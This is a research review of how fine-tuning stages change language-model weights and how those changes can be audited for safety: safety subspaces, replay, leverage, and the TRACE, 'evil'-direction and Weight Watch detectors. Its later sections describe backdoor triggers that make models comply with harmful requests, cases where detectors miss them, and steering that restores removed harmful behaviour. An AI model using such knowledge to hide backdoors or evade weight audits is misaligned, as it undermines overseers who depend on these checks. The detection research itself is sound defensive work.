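Perhaps safety has its own directions somewhere other than among V's strongest. To look for them, the team compared the main directions of different updates using a measure called *mode subspace overlap* (MSO). For each update, they take the smallest number of singular directions that accounts for a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

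MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The MSO is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. In d dimensions, random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ have an expected MSO of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, in three dimensions, a line at 45 degrees to a plane has an MSO of 0.5 with it, which is lower than the 0.67 expected for a random line.

If there were a safety subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. MSO ignores the sign of a change along a direction, so it would detect this overlap even though the two updates have opposite effects. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But in the aligned models, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates did not have the strongest overlap in any layer of any model.

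The training setup could explain some of this. The harmful and mathematics updates came from short training runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the developer's alignment training was much longer and started from the base model. So the team also trained its own safety-tuned models from the base models. In these, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update and much less with the harmful update. The findings also held when the safety tuning used DPO.

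These tests are strong evidence against a safety subspace among the largest weight changes, but weaker evidence against a small set of directions that contributes little energy. LSSF, for instance, selects its directions using the model's outputs on harmful questions, regardless of the size of the weight changes.

### Does the same repair work for every task?

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, tested whether the directions stay the same across tasks. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B in eight professional domains, including medicine, law and chemistry. In each pair, one adapter learned only from domain data and the other from the same data plus safety examples. The difference between them is the *safety displacement*, the change that would turn the unsafe adapter into the safe one.

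Across 5,488 comparisons between matching matrices, displacements from different domains had a mean cosine of 0.028, and none exceeded 0.30 in absolute value. The mean cosine between an adapter and its safety-retrained version was 0.207. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe, though they don't rule out a larger subspace that covers several domains.

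0.207 is an imperfect baseline because it measures the similarity of two whole adapters, while 0.028 measures the similarity of two differences between adapters. Each difference also includes chance variation between the two training runs. A better baseline would come from repeating the training in one domain with new random seeds and measuring how well the two displacements agree. That agreement could also be low, as it was for Liang and colleagues' PPO preference vectors.

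A cosine of 0.028 is also consistent with the displacements having a small part in common. Suppose every displacement has the same length and is the sum of a shared safety part and a part unique to its domain, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The shared part would then account for 2.8% of each displacement's squared length, so its own length would be about 17% of the displacement's. By comparison, two random changes to a matrix with ten million entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003.

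A weight change that small can have a large effect. The team's own repair method, NeWTral, uses neural networks trained on pairs of unsafe and safe adapters to convert new unsafe adapters into safe ones. One network's changes were about a quarter as large as those needed to reach the safe versions, and their cosine similarity with the needed changes was just 0.10. Yet the network lowered the attack success rate for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 63% to 12%.

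Another network turned the adapters from all eight domains into almost the same adapter, with a mean cosine of 0.91 between them. This nearly uniform repair also made the models much safer, but the adapters kept only 67% of their domain knowledge, compared with 95% for the first network. When the team left a domain out of the training data, attack success by one measure was only 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than with the domain included, so some of what the networks learned about repairing adapters must carry over between domains.

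The weight changes for different domains are nearly unrelated, but they seem to strengthen the same signal inside the model. Converting an unsafe adapter moved the model's activations for harmful prompts by 36.7 along a single direction linked to refusal, but by only 6.1 for harmless questions.

In the same study, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 71% to 54%, and CSULoRA lowered it from 54% to 44%. Both reductions are much smaller than the best ones in the CSULoRA paper. The setting was unfavourable for Safe LoRA, at least. Its adapters were applied to base models that had never learned to refuse, so shrinking an update could not restore an earlier safe state.

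### Evidence that safety updates stay out of the way

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that seems to contradict these tests. They trained models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, either with LoRA or by changing all the weights. Changing all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B cut the jailbreak success rate from 18.3% to 0.05%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3. LoRA cut the success rate to 0.45% and left the knowledge score at 53.5.

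To explain the difference, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight update with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. Each comparison gives 64 cosines, and the similarity score is the largest. This score was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA adapters trained on finance or code were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and they reduced general performance more.

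Both results can be true because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the weights the model already has, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another. Suppose a layer's main direction is (1, 0), and safety training and mathematics training both change the layer along (0, 1). Both updates are at right angles to the main direction, so adding safety would leave that direction unchanged. But any projection that later removed harmful changes along (0, 1) would also remove what mathematics training added.

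The low similarity is also limited evidence about interference, because the comparison covers only eight singular directions and a matrix 4,096 entries wide can have 4,096. If the original matrix has full rank, it uses every input direction to some extent, so no update can be at right angles to all of them. Chance alone would also give low scores, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.016, and the largest of several thousand such values would be around 0.06. LoRA's safety updates are thus about as close to the model's main directions as random ones would be, and the high similarity after full training is the unusual result.

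### How projection can work without a safety subspace

Projection can make a model safer just by shrinking the update. Refusal is close to all or nothing, while a skill often improves gradually. Suppose a model stops refusing a request once fine-tuning shifts it by more than 0.5 on some scale, and the full update shifts it by 0.8. Shrinking the update to 60% reduces the shift to 0.48, so the model refuses again. If the skill grows in proportion to the update, the model keeps 60% of the gain.

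CSULoRA's result for the Llama model looks much like this. The model kept 60% of the gain in instruction following, while attack success fell back to its original level. The Gemma result doesn't fit as well, because that model's instruction score rose slightly above ordinary LoRA's.

One of Ponkshe and colleagues' random controls also suggests that shrinking an update can reduce harmfulness more than it reduces a useful skill. In Llama 2 7B, adding only the part of each update along a random half of V's directions, which had no special connection with safety, kept half of the gain in mathematics but only about a fifth of the added harmfulness. The other four models showed no clear gap, so shrinkage doesn't always favour the useful skill.

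Projection can therefore be a practical repair when a developer tunes it for one model and one adapter and checks both safety and the new skill. Success in that case doesn't show that the directions it kept are the ones that are responsible for the model's safety.

### Several tasks in a row

Projection faces a harder problem when a model learns one task after another. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on code, German news summaries and science questions, in all six orders. None of the training data was meant to be harmful, but average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

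How much a task harms safety depends on the training before it. When Llama learned science questions first, attack success was only 10.4% after that task, but when it learned them last, average attack success was 47.7% at the end of the sequence.

The study included Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5 and the same V for every task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado completed the whole sequence of fine-tuning before projecting the saved adapters in order. Each later adapter was therefore trained on a model whose earlier adapters had not been projected. Like a removal effect, the result shows what happens when existing updates are repaired, and can't show how training would have gone with projection in place.

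Judging each update separately can also miss updates that cancel along the alignment direction when added together. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and two tasks change the weights by (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With an exact projector, each update has a similarity of 0.71 to its projection, so both pass a threshold of 0.5 and are left unchanged. Their sum, (0, 2), has no component along the alignment direction, so the same rule would have projected it if applied to the total change.

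#### Replaying safety examples

The main experiments tested *replay*, which mixes earlier kinds of examples into each new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful. They used the examples in two ways. *Supervised exposure* trains the model to give the supplied safe or helpful answer. *Distillation* trains it to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. These are averages over three task orders for Mistral:

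| Training | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| With exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 |

Exposure made Mistral far safer than it was originally, but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult test. Distillation kept the model close to its original behaviour, including much of its tendency to help with harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they did not reveal the extra refusals.

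The two effects were not additive. Compared with training on the tasks alone, exposure lowered attack success by 68.6 points and distillation lowered it by 22.9. Together, these reductions would have brought attack success to −21.9%. It can't go below zero, which explains at least part of why the effects were not additive.

The team also tracked the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. On Mistral, distillation kept this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while exposure reduced the similarity to 0.72. Yet attacks succeeded much less often after exposure. On Llama, removing the direction from the activations eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after exposure. Training can therefore produce refusals that hardly depend on the original direction, so it is risky to judge a model's safety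 by how well it has preserved that direction.

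## How the weight changes of different stages differ

Researchers could tell which kind of training stage produced a weight difference if each kind left a recognisable mark, and the most obvious candidate is size. In Olmo 3, SFT changed the weights by about 15% of their total length, while DPO and RLVR each changed them by about 0.1% or less. Because of this gap, the stages after SFT hardly altered the direction of Olmo 3 Instruct's total weight difference, even though DPO made the model much more likely to give in to mistaken users. Measuring how different stages affect a model therefore requires looking at what each weight change does as well as its size.

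### Output change per unit of weight change

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) proposes such a measure, called *leverage*. It compares how much a weight change alters the model's outputs with how much a random change of the same size would alter them at the same checkpoint. A leverage of 1 means the change has no more effect than a random one.

The measure of output change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small step α along a weight change Δ,

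KL ≈ ½ α² ΔᵀFΔ

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to each weight and each pair of weights. ΔᵀFΔ is called the Fisher quadratic form because doubling Δ quadruples it. At one position in a text, it equals the variance of the changes in the model's scores for the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and a weight change raises only the first one's score by 0.2, the variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the change raises both scores by 0.2, the variance is 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

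Leverage is then

ρ = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / average of (RᵀFR / ‖R‖²)

where the average is over random directions R. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent weights, one with a sensitivity of 1,000 and the others with a sensitivity of 1. Random directions average about 2, so a change to the sensitive weight alone has a leverage of 500, and a change to any other weight has a leverage of 0.5.

F is far too large to write down for a real model, but the calculation requires only the rate at which the scores change along Δ. Computing that rate takes about as long as three ordinary passes through the model. Shiromani averaged the results over about 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, mathematics and code.

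| Stage | Size of change (% of the weights' length) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining and midtraining | 37–38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from the base model (RL-Zero) | 0.06–0.15 | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | 0.07–0.11 | 410–665 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14 | 378–22,570 |

Most of these models belong to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 family. The last two rows also include Tülu 3, and the DPO row includes Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral. One of the two SFT values covers two SFT runs, because Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and the measurement starts from the base model.

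The size of a stage delta is a poor measure of its effect on behaviour. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT change is 183 times as long as the DPO change. The effect grows with the square of the length, so SFT's effect would be about 34,000 times as large as DPO's if the outputs were equally sensitive in every direction. With leverages of 5.7 for SFT and 6,165 for DPO, the ratio falls to about 31. This figure is rough because the approximation breaks down for changes as large as SFT's and the two measurements start from different checkpoints.

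But a stage with higher leverage doesn't necessarily matter more for a given behaviour. One of the two weight changes in the first row covers only midtraining and the long-document stage. Olmo 3's mathematics score more than doubled during those two stages, yet the weight change had a leverage of 0.78, slightly below that of a random change. Leverage counts every change in the outputs, whether useful or not, and averages over ordinary text, so it can easily miss what a stage did for one skill.

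Leverage also can't reliably distinguish DPO from RLVR. Zephyr's DPO change has lower leverage than any RLVR change in the table, while Tülu 3's DPO change has 60 times the leverage of Zephyr's.

High leverage could mean that a stage mostly changed the model's sensitive weights. To test this, Shiromani kept the size of each weight's change but randomized its sign. The real DPO and RLVR changes altered the outputs at least 264 times as much as the randomized ones. Most of the effect of the real changes therefore depends on how the changes to different weights combine.

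Leverage also depends on which checkpoints one compares. Over 814 steps near the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, it was 4 to 15 on prose and 750 on mathematical text. Over 30,000 steps or more, it was close to 1 on prose. In the paper's simplified model of late training, gradient noise pushes the weights hardest along sensitive directions, but training also pulls them back fastest there, so over many steps the weights drift about equally far in every direction.

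### Distance and recipe

The stages in the table moved the weights by very different distances, which might explain their different leverages. Shiromani checked this by training a small Qwen model with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, and measuring leverage during training. In the SFT run with the lowest learning rate, leverage fell from 267 to 35 as the weight change grew from 0.024% to 0.13% of the weights' length. Leverage fell more slowly in DPO. It stayed between 200 and 320 in the GRPO runs, though these lasted only 150 steps.

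At a distance of 0.1%, DPO had two to four times the leverage of SFT. In the released models, the ratio ranges from about 70 to 4,000, and much of this larger gap probably reflects how far each stage moved the weights. SFT started at about the same leverage as GRPO. In larger Qwen models, with 7 billion weights, leverage was higher but showed the same decline for SFT and DPO.

The DPO changes in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were still 3 to 73 times above the curves from these larger models. To find out why, Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 from its published SFT checkpoint, using the published recipe and two different data orders. The weights moved by 0.0859% and 0.0855% of their length, compared with 0.0852% in the official model. Leverage was 1,447 and 1,504, compared with 1,452. The published recipe therefore reproduces everything that this measure can detect in the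 official stage. However, two weight changes can match on all of these summary measures and still produce different behaviour.

A plain DPO recipe from the same checkpoint gave a leverage of only 237 to 311 at the same distance, about a fifth of the official recipe's. Three differences could explain this. The official recipe divides each answer's log-probability by its length, uses batches of 128 pairs instead of 8, and has its own preference data. Shorter runs that left out one component at a time gave these results at a distance of 0.04%:

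| Recipe | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 2,711 |
| Without its loss | 495 |
| Without its data | 1,528 |
| With a shorter text limit | 2,804 |

The loss was the most important component, but its effect depended on the large batches. With the official loss and data at a constant learning rate, leverage was 2,236 with batches of 128 and 500 with batches of 8. With the ordinary DPO loss, the small Qwen model had about the same leverage at either batch size.

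The official RLVR stage of the same OLMo 2 model has a leverage of 563, which is lower than the official DPO stage's but higher than the plain DPO recipe's. Someone who learned from the official models that DPO has more leverage than RLVR would get the order wrong for a developer who used the plain recipe, because an apparent difference between kinds of stage can come from one laboratory's recipe.

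### Effects of numerical precision

Many developers store weights in *bf16*, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1. To avoid this, some training setups keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates can accumulate. Shiromani trained models with and without this copy. Without it, rounding stopped 99% of the weights from ever changing at the lowest learning rate, and 36% to 46% at the highest.

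After SFT had moved the weights by 0.2%, leverage was about 7 without a 32-bit copy of the weights and 32 with one. Without the copy, only small weights could move at low learning rates, because bf16 values lie closer together near zero. The update therefore looked selective, but only because rounding had frozen the other weights.

Rounding can also mislead people who train carefully but publish their checkpoints in bf16. When Shiromani rounded the repeated OLMo 2 models to bf16, 48% of their weights were identical to their starting values, the same share as in the official model. Rounding changed leverage by only 3%, but anyone who counted the changed weights would conclude that DPO had not changed about half of them. Rounding can therefore produce sparse changes in DPO like those that researchers have described as characteristic of RLVR.

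### Scaling up a stage's change

ExPO improved some models by adding part of the weight change from preference training a second time. Shiromani tested whether simple measurements could predict which weight changes tolerate this, and registered the predictions before running the benchmarks. The first prediction rule used the distance over which the KL approximation held. It was right for five of the eight changes that gave a usable result at 1.5 times their original size.

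A second rule used size alone. It predicted that a change below 1% of the weights' length would keep at least half of its accuracy gain at 1.5 times its size, and that a larger one would lose more than half. The rule was right in all three usable cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but in only one of five on the harder MATH-500. These are the five MATH-500 cases, with accuracy in per cent on 200 problems:

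| Weight change | Size (%) | Not added | Original size | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 0.09 | 16 | 31 | 33 | 28 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, RLVR | 0.2 | 41 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, all post-training | 1.3 | 36 | 53 | 56 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, all post-training | 4.2 | 15 | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, all post-training | 6.3 | 5 | 19 | 15 | 1 |

When scaled to 1.5 times its size, the small RLVR weight change lost almost all of its gain, while the three largest changes kept more than half of theirs. When doubled, two of those three lost all of their gain.

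The tests are inconclusive, as Shiromani acknowledges. Another 16 changes gave no usable MATH-500 result because the original change didn't raise accuracy by the required ten points. The output format also affected the scores. When scaled to 1.5 times its original size, the SmolLM2 change lost its entire gain on GSM8K but kept 71% of its gain on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the model mostly stopped writing "The answer is" before its result, so the scoring program often picked the wrong number even though the reasoning was still correct.

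### The path of the weights during RLVR

The path the weights take during training may be more informative about a stage than their final values. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the value of each weight over an RLVR run. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Most R² values were near 0.8 for RLVR and near 0.4 for SFT of the same base model. For RLVR, R² stayed above 0.7 across 13 settings with different models, data and algorithms.

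A weight that moved at random would have an average R² of about 0.44, because a random path usually drifts away from its starting point. The SFT result is therefore not evidence of a steady trend, but the RLVR result is well above this baseline.

Wang and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The paths stayed straight with a learning rate ten times as high, with a simpler optimizer, and without SFT before RLVR. They think the cause is noise in the training signal. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a good step in a failed solution counts as bad. This noise obscures rare patterns, and only the most common features of successful answers push the weights consistently in one direction.

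To test this, they added noise to SFT. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, then fell as they added more. The rise supports their explanation, but it closes less than half of the gap to RLVR. Straight paths may therefore be a mark of noisy training in general, and SFT on poor data could produce them too.

Wang and colleagues also extended the line between two checkpoints to predict later ones. When they extrapolated from the first 300 steps, accuracy on competition mathematics improved until about step 900 of the extended line and then declined. A straight path doesn't guarantee steady changes in behaviour. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Alparslan and colleagues tested, the rate of instrumental responses appeared to rise early in RLVR and then fell well below its starting level.

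#### One direction over time

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, reduce the path further. For each weight matrix, they apply singular value decomposition to the total changes at every checkpoint to find the one direction that best describes them all. They can then represent each checkpoint with a single number per matrix, which measures how far the weights have moved in that direction. Models rebuilt this way kept nearly all of the accuracy that RLVR had added on MATH, a set of competition problems. The numbers also grew almost linearly during training, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

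This fit is less remarkable than it looks, because each checkpoint includes all the earlier steps, so even random changes line up over time. If every entry of a large matrix took independent random steps, the best single direction would still contain about 81% of the total squared change, and its R² would be about 0.96.

The accuracy of predicted models is better evidence that the direction matters. Wei and colleagues found the direction from the first 75 of 500 training steps and extended it to step 500. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 48.2% on MATH before training and 71.5% after the full run. The predicted model scored 71.6%, while ExPO reached 67.7% from the same early steps. For an 8-billion-weight model, the predicted version scored slightly lower than the fully trained one, at 87.4% compared with 88.5%. These tests all used mathematics, so they don't show whether the same direction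 would predict changes in safety or sycophancy.

#### One direction within a matrix

"Rank-1" has a different meaning in some other work on RLVR. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, start from the total change to each matrix and keep only the pattern with the largest singular value. According to an earlier study that they cite, a model with only this pattern reasons almost as well as the fully trained one. The pattern makes up only a small part of the weight change, so they scale it up until its norm matches that of the whole change.

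For example, suppose a change has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.5. The largest pattern accounts for about 4% of the squared length, and scaling it up to the length of the full change multiplies it by about five. The resulting model shows what the pattern can do when amplified, but not how much it contributed at its original strength. For the same reason, negation with a large λ doesn't measure the effect of removing a stage.

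Ye and colleagues found that keeping only this pattern usually reduced other abilities. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the score for following instructions fell from 53.4 to 46.7, and the safety score fell from 86.6 to 82.2. They conclude that the rest of the change preserves these abilities. Another possible explanation is that the amplified pattern damaged them. Testing the pattern at its original strength would help separate the two.

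One Llama model behaved differently, with its safety score rising from 45.2 to 66.1 when Ye and colleagues kept only the largest pattern in its weight change. This model had gone through SFT both before and after reinforcement learning, so its total weight change combined the effects of several stages. They suggest that its largest pattern therefore doesn't represent only the reasoning gains from RLVR.

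### SFT and RLVR from the same starting point

The best comparison between two kinds of training uses the same base model and data for both. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, had this for SFT and RLVR, using public versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model. They report three differences between the two task vectors:

- The SFT vector is about 30 times as long as the RLVR vector.
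- The two vectors have opposite signs for 44.91% of the weights.
- Their largest changes are distributed differently among the parts of the model.

The difference in length could partly come from the training settings. When the team trained its own versions of other models, it used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RLVR. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so this difference alone would make SFT's change much larger if both runs had a similar number of steps.

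Two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs on half of the weights, though Yuan and colleagues describe the opposite signs they find as severe interference. They reduce the conflict to 7.1% by keeping only the largest 10% of the entries in each vector. Most of this reduction comes from deleting entries, because an SFT vector with values for only 10% of the weights would by chance have the opposite sign for 5% of the RLVR entries.

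The third difference is hard to interpret because, for the model's output layer, the paper attributes the larger share to RLVR in its text but to SFT in its table.

Two standard merging methods failed on these vectors. The SFT model averaged 44.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and the RLVR model 45.5%. The model merged with TIES-Merging scored 37.8%. This method gives each weight's change the sign with the larger total magnitude across the vectors. Because the SFT vector is much longer, it determines the sign in nearly every case where the two disagree. The model merged with DARE, the random-deletion step that RESTA also used, scored 14.5%.

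Shiromani's measurements help to explain when DARE works. If it keeps a fraction p of the entries, the expected damage relative to the change's own effect is about

(1 − p) / (p ρ_sign)

where ρ_sign is the leverage compared with copies that have random signs. For OLMo 2's RLVR change, ρ_sign is 474. Keeping 10% of the entries should therefore cause damage of 1.9%, and the measured value was 2.0%. For an SFT change with a ρ_sign of 3, the same formula gives 300%, which means that the method fails. But Yuan and colleagues report deleting only 10% of the entries, for which the formula gives about 4%. Random deletion alone therefore probably doesn't explain DARE's very low score.

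Simply adding both full vectors to the base model worked much better than either method. It scored 47.8%, more than either parent model and almost as much as a model trained with SFT and then RL (48.2%). Yuan and colleagues' method, which deletes small entries and searches for the best strength of each vector, reached 49.3%. The lower scores of the first two methods therefore had more to do with how they merge the vectors than with combining them at all.

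The result also fits the leverage measurements. The RLVR vector is a thirtieth as long as the SFT vector, yet adding it to the SFT model raised the average by 3.7 points. The two improvements largely overlapped. SFT alone raised the base model's average by 25.1 points and RLVR alone by 26.5, but the two vectors together raised it by only 28.8.

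## Reading what was trained from a weight difference

The size and path of a weight change show something about how developers trained a model, but little about what they trained it to do. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often also get the weights it started from, but not the training data. Testing the model finds only the behaviours someone thinks to test for.

Inspecting the two checkpoints could support three claims. The weight change may resemble the changes that harmful training produces. It may contain a behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests after a secret password. Or the training stage that made the change may have caused a behaviour in the final model. The four methods below can provide evidence for the first two claims, but they don't test which stage caused the behaviour.

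### Comparing an update with known training runs

Bao, Zhang and colleagues developed TRACE, described in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), to detect whether SFT taught a model to comply with harmful requests. It uses only weights and never runs the model:

1. Train reference copies of the base model with three objectives: answering harmful requests, refusing them, and ordinary tasks such as chat, mathematics and code.
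2. Subtract the base weights from each copy and average the updates for each objective. Let μ_C be the average for harmful answers, and μ_N the midpoint between the averages for refusals and ordinary tasks.
3. Find the numbers a and b, neither of them negative, that bring aμ_C + bμ_N as close as possible to the unknown update.
4. Calculate the score a/(a + b), which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

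Suppose μ_C is (3, 1), μ_N is (1, 3) and the unknown update is (5, 7). Then a = 1 and b = 2 fit exactly, and the score is 0.33. An update twice as long, (10, 14), gets the same score because the score doesn't depend on length. In a real model, much of the update may lie outside the plane of the two averages, and the score doesn't measure that part.

Bao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Olmo 3 Instruct. They used LoRA to fine-tune each one on sets of 100 examples, varying the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. The score ranked the fine-tuned models almost perfectly by harmful share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. But it doesn't estimate the share itself. For a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the average score was 0.10 when none of the examples were harmful and 0.85 when all of them were.

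Harmful training data also contain harmful questions, so the score might depend on the questions and not on the answers. To test this, the team trained matched pairs of models on the same questions, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model of each pair learned to answer the harmful questions and the other to refuse them. The measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. TRACE reached 0.991 on matched cases in a comparison of possible designs and 0.988 in the main evaluation. Accuracy depended on the share of harmful questions:

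| Harmful questions in the data | AUROC, compared with ordinary training | AUROC, compared with matched refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The matched test may be easier than it looks because all the refusals, for both the references and the tested models, came from the same eight fixed templates. Part of the separation could come from that shared wording. However, the tested models in the middle column were trained without refusals, and TRACE still separated them almost perfectly from 5% upwards.

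#### What the reference bank contains

The full bank had 16 reference runs for each objective. With one run per objective, the score still ranked models well (correlations of 0.92 to 0.96), but a model's score varied noticeably with the choice of references. By the team's criteria, Llama and Mistral needed four references per objective to come close to the full bank, while Qwen and Olmo needed eight.

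The kind of reference matters more than the number. TRACE still separated compliance from refusal perfectly when the harmful data for the references and the tested models came from different collections. But it failed on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Its AUROC was 0.232, well below chance, so backdoored models usually looked less harmful than clean ones. Adding eight backdoored references per model raised the AUROC to only about 0.35, and adding 24 raised it to 0.721. A low score therefore means the update doesn't resemble the harmful references in the bank, but the model may still be dangerous in some other way.

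Higher scores were associated with higher attack success, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 across 300 checkpoints. Much of this association came from differences between the three objectives and between short and long training. After Bao and colleagues controlled for both, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18 for the four models. The score is better evidence of a model's training objective than of how unsafe the model became.

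### Similarity to an "evil" direction

A simpler method needs only one reference direction, the difference in weights between a model trained towards a trait and one trained against it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which introduces contrastive weight steering, uses "evil" directions of this kind to look for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

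They fine-tuned models on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and on control datasets, then measured the cosine similarity between each weight change and the evil directions. Apart from a few odd cases, they could tell from the cosine similarity which changes came from the misalignment datasets. The comparison didn't require any prompts on which the model misbehaved.

Some of the evil directions came from answers to personality questions and others from emergent misalignment datasets. The personality questions provide the stronger test, because two misalignment datasets may produce similar updates for reasons unrelated to evil, such as a shared format.

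The team calls this evidence preliminary and doubts that one possibly unreliable number would be much use in practice. Like steering, the method may miss subtler kinds of misalignment. It would also miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning while it runs rather than from a persona that training encouraged.

Cosine similarity also works less well for long training stages, because everything else a stage teaches lowers it. Suppose the evil direction is (0, 0, 1). An update of (4, 0, 2) has a cosine of 0.45 with it, while an update of (8, 0, 2) has a cosine of 0.24, although both move the model equally far in the evil direction. A large SFT stage with a few harmful examples could therefore have a lower cosine than a small stage with the same harmful examples.

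### Weight Watch

Neither score reveals a behaviour that the auditor didn't already have in mind. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes a method, Weight Watch, that needs no reference models or list of suspected behaviours. It applies singular value decomposition to the weight difference and looks for text that produces unusual activity along the difference's main directions.

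If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix and x is the matrix's input, the change adds this to the output:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term depends on how far the input lies along one direction, vᵢ, and changes the output along another, uᵢ. Suppose σ₁ is 4. For ordinary text, v₁ · x might be 0.05, which shifts the output by 0.2 along u₁. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a secret trigger, v₁ · x might be 0.9 for the trigger, and the shift would be 3.6. The monitoring has three steps:

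1. Take the two matrices in each layer that feed directly into the model's running internal state, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag any new text that falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

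False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If n ordinary texts arrive in random order, the last one has a 2/n chance of setting a new highest or lowest value for a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so after a million texts the limit is about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups, each with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, Weight Watch flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%. That trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already covered it. Weight Watch did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

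They also tested three models that researchers had trained to forget a topic or to stop producing harmful content. Weight Watch flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the responses about the removed material. Changing the third model's activations along the directions Weight Watch found, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%.

#### Auditing public models

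Weight Watch can also suggest what a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each direction, a language model summarized the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emojis most often, but Llama used them less often than OLMo despite having one more such direction.

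OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare the directions with a sample of its SFT and DPO examples. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% but accounted for only 15 directions, compared with 64 for Llama. They suggest that a topic's presence in the data may not be enough to change behaviour, which is consistent with OLMo's poor performance in mathematics. Some changes may also have been too small to appear among the top 20 directions.

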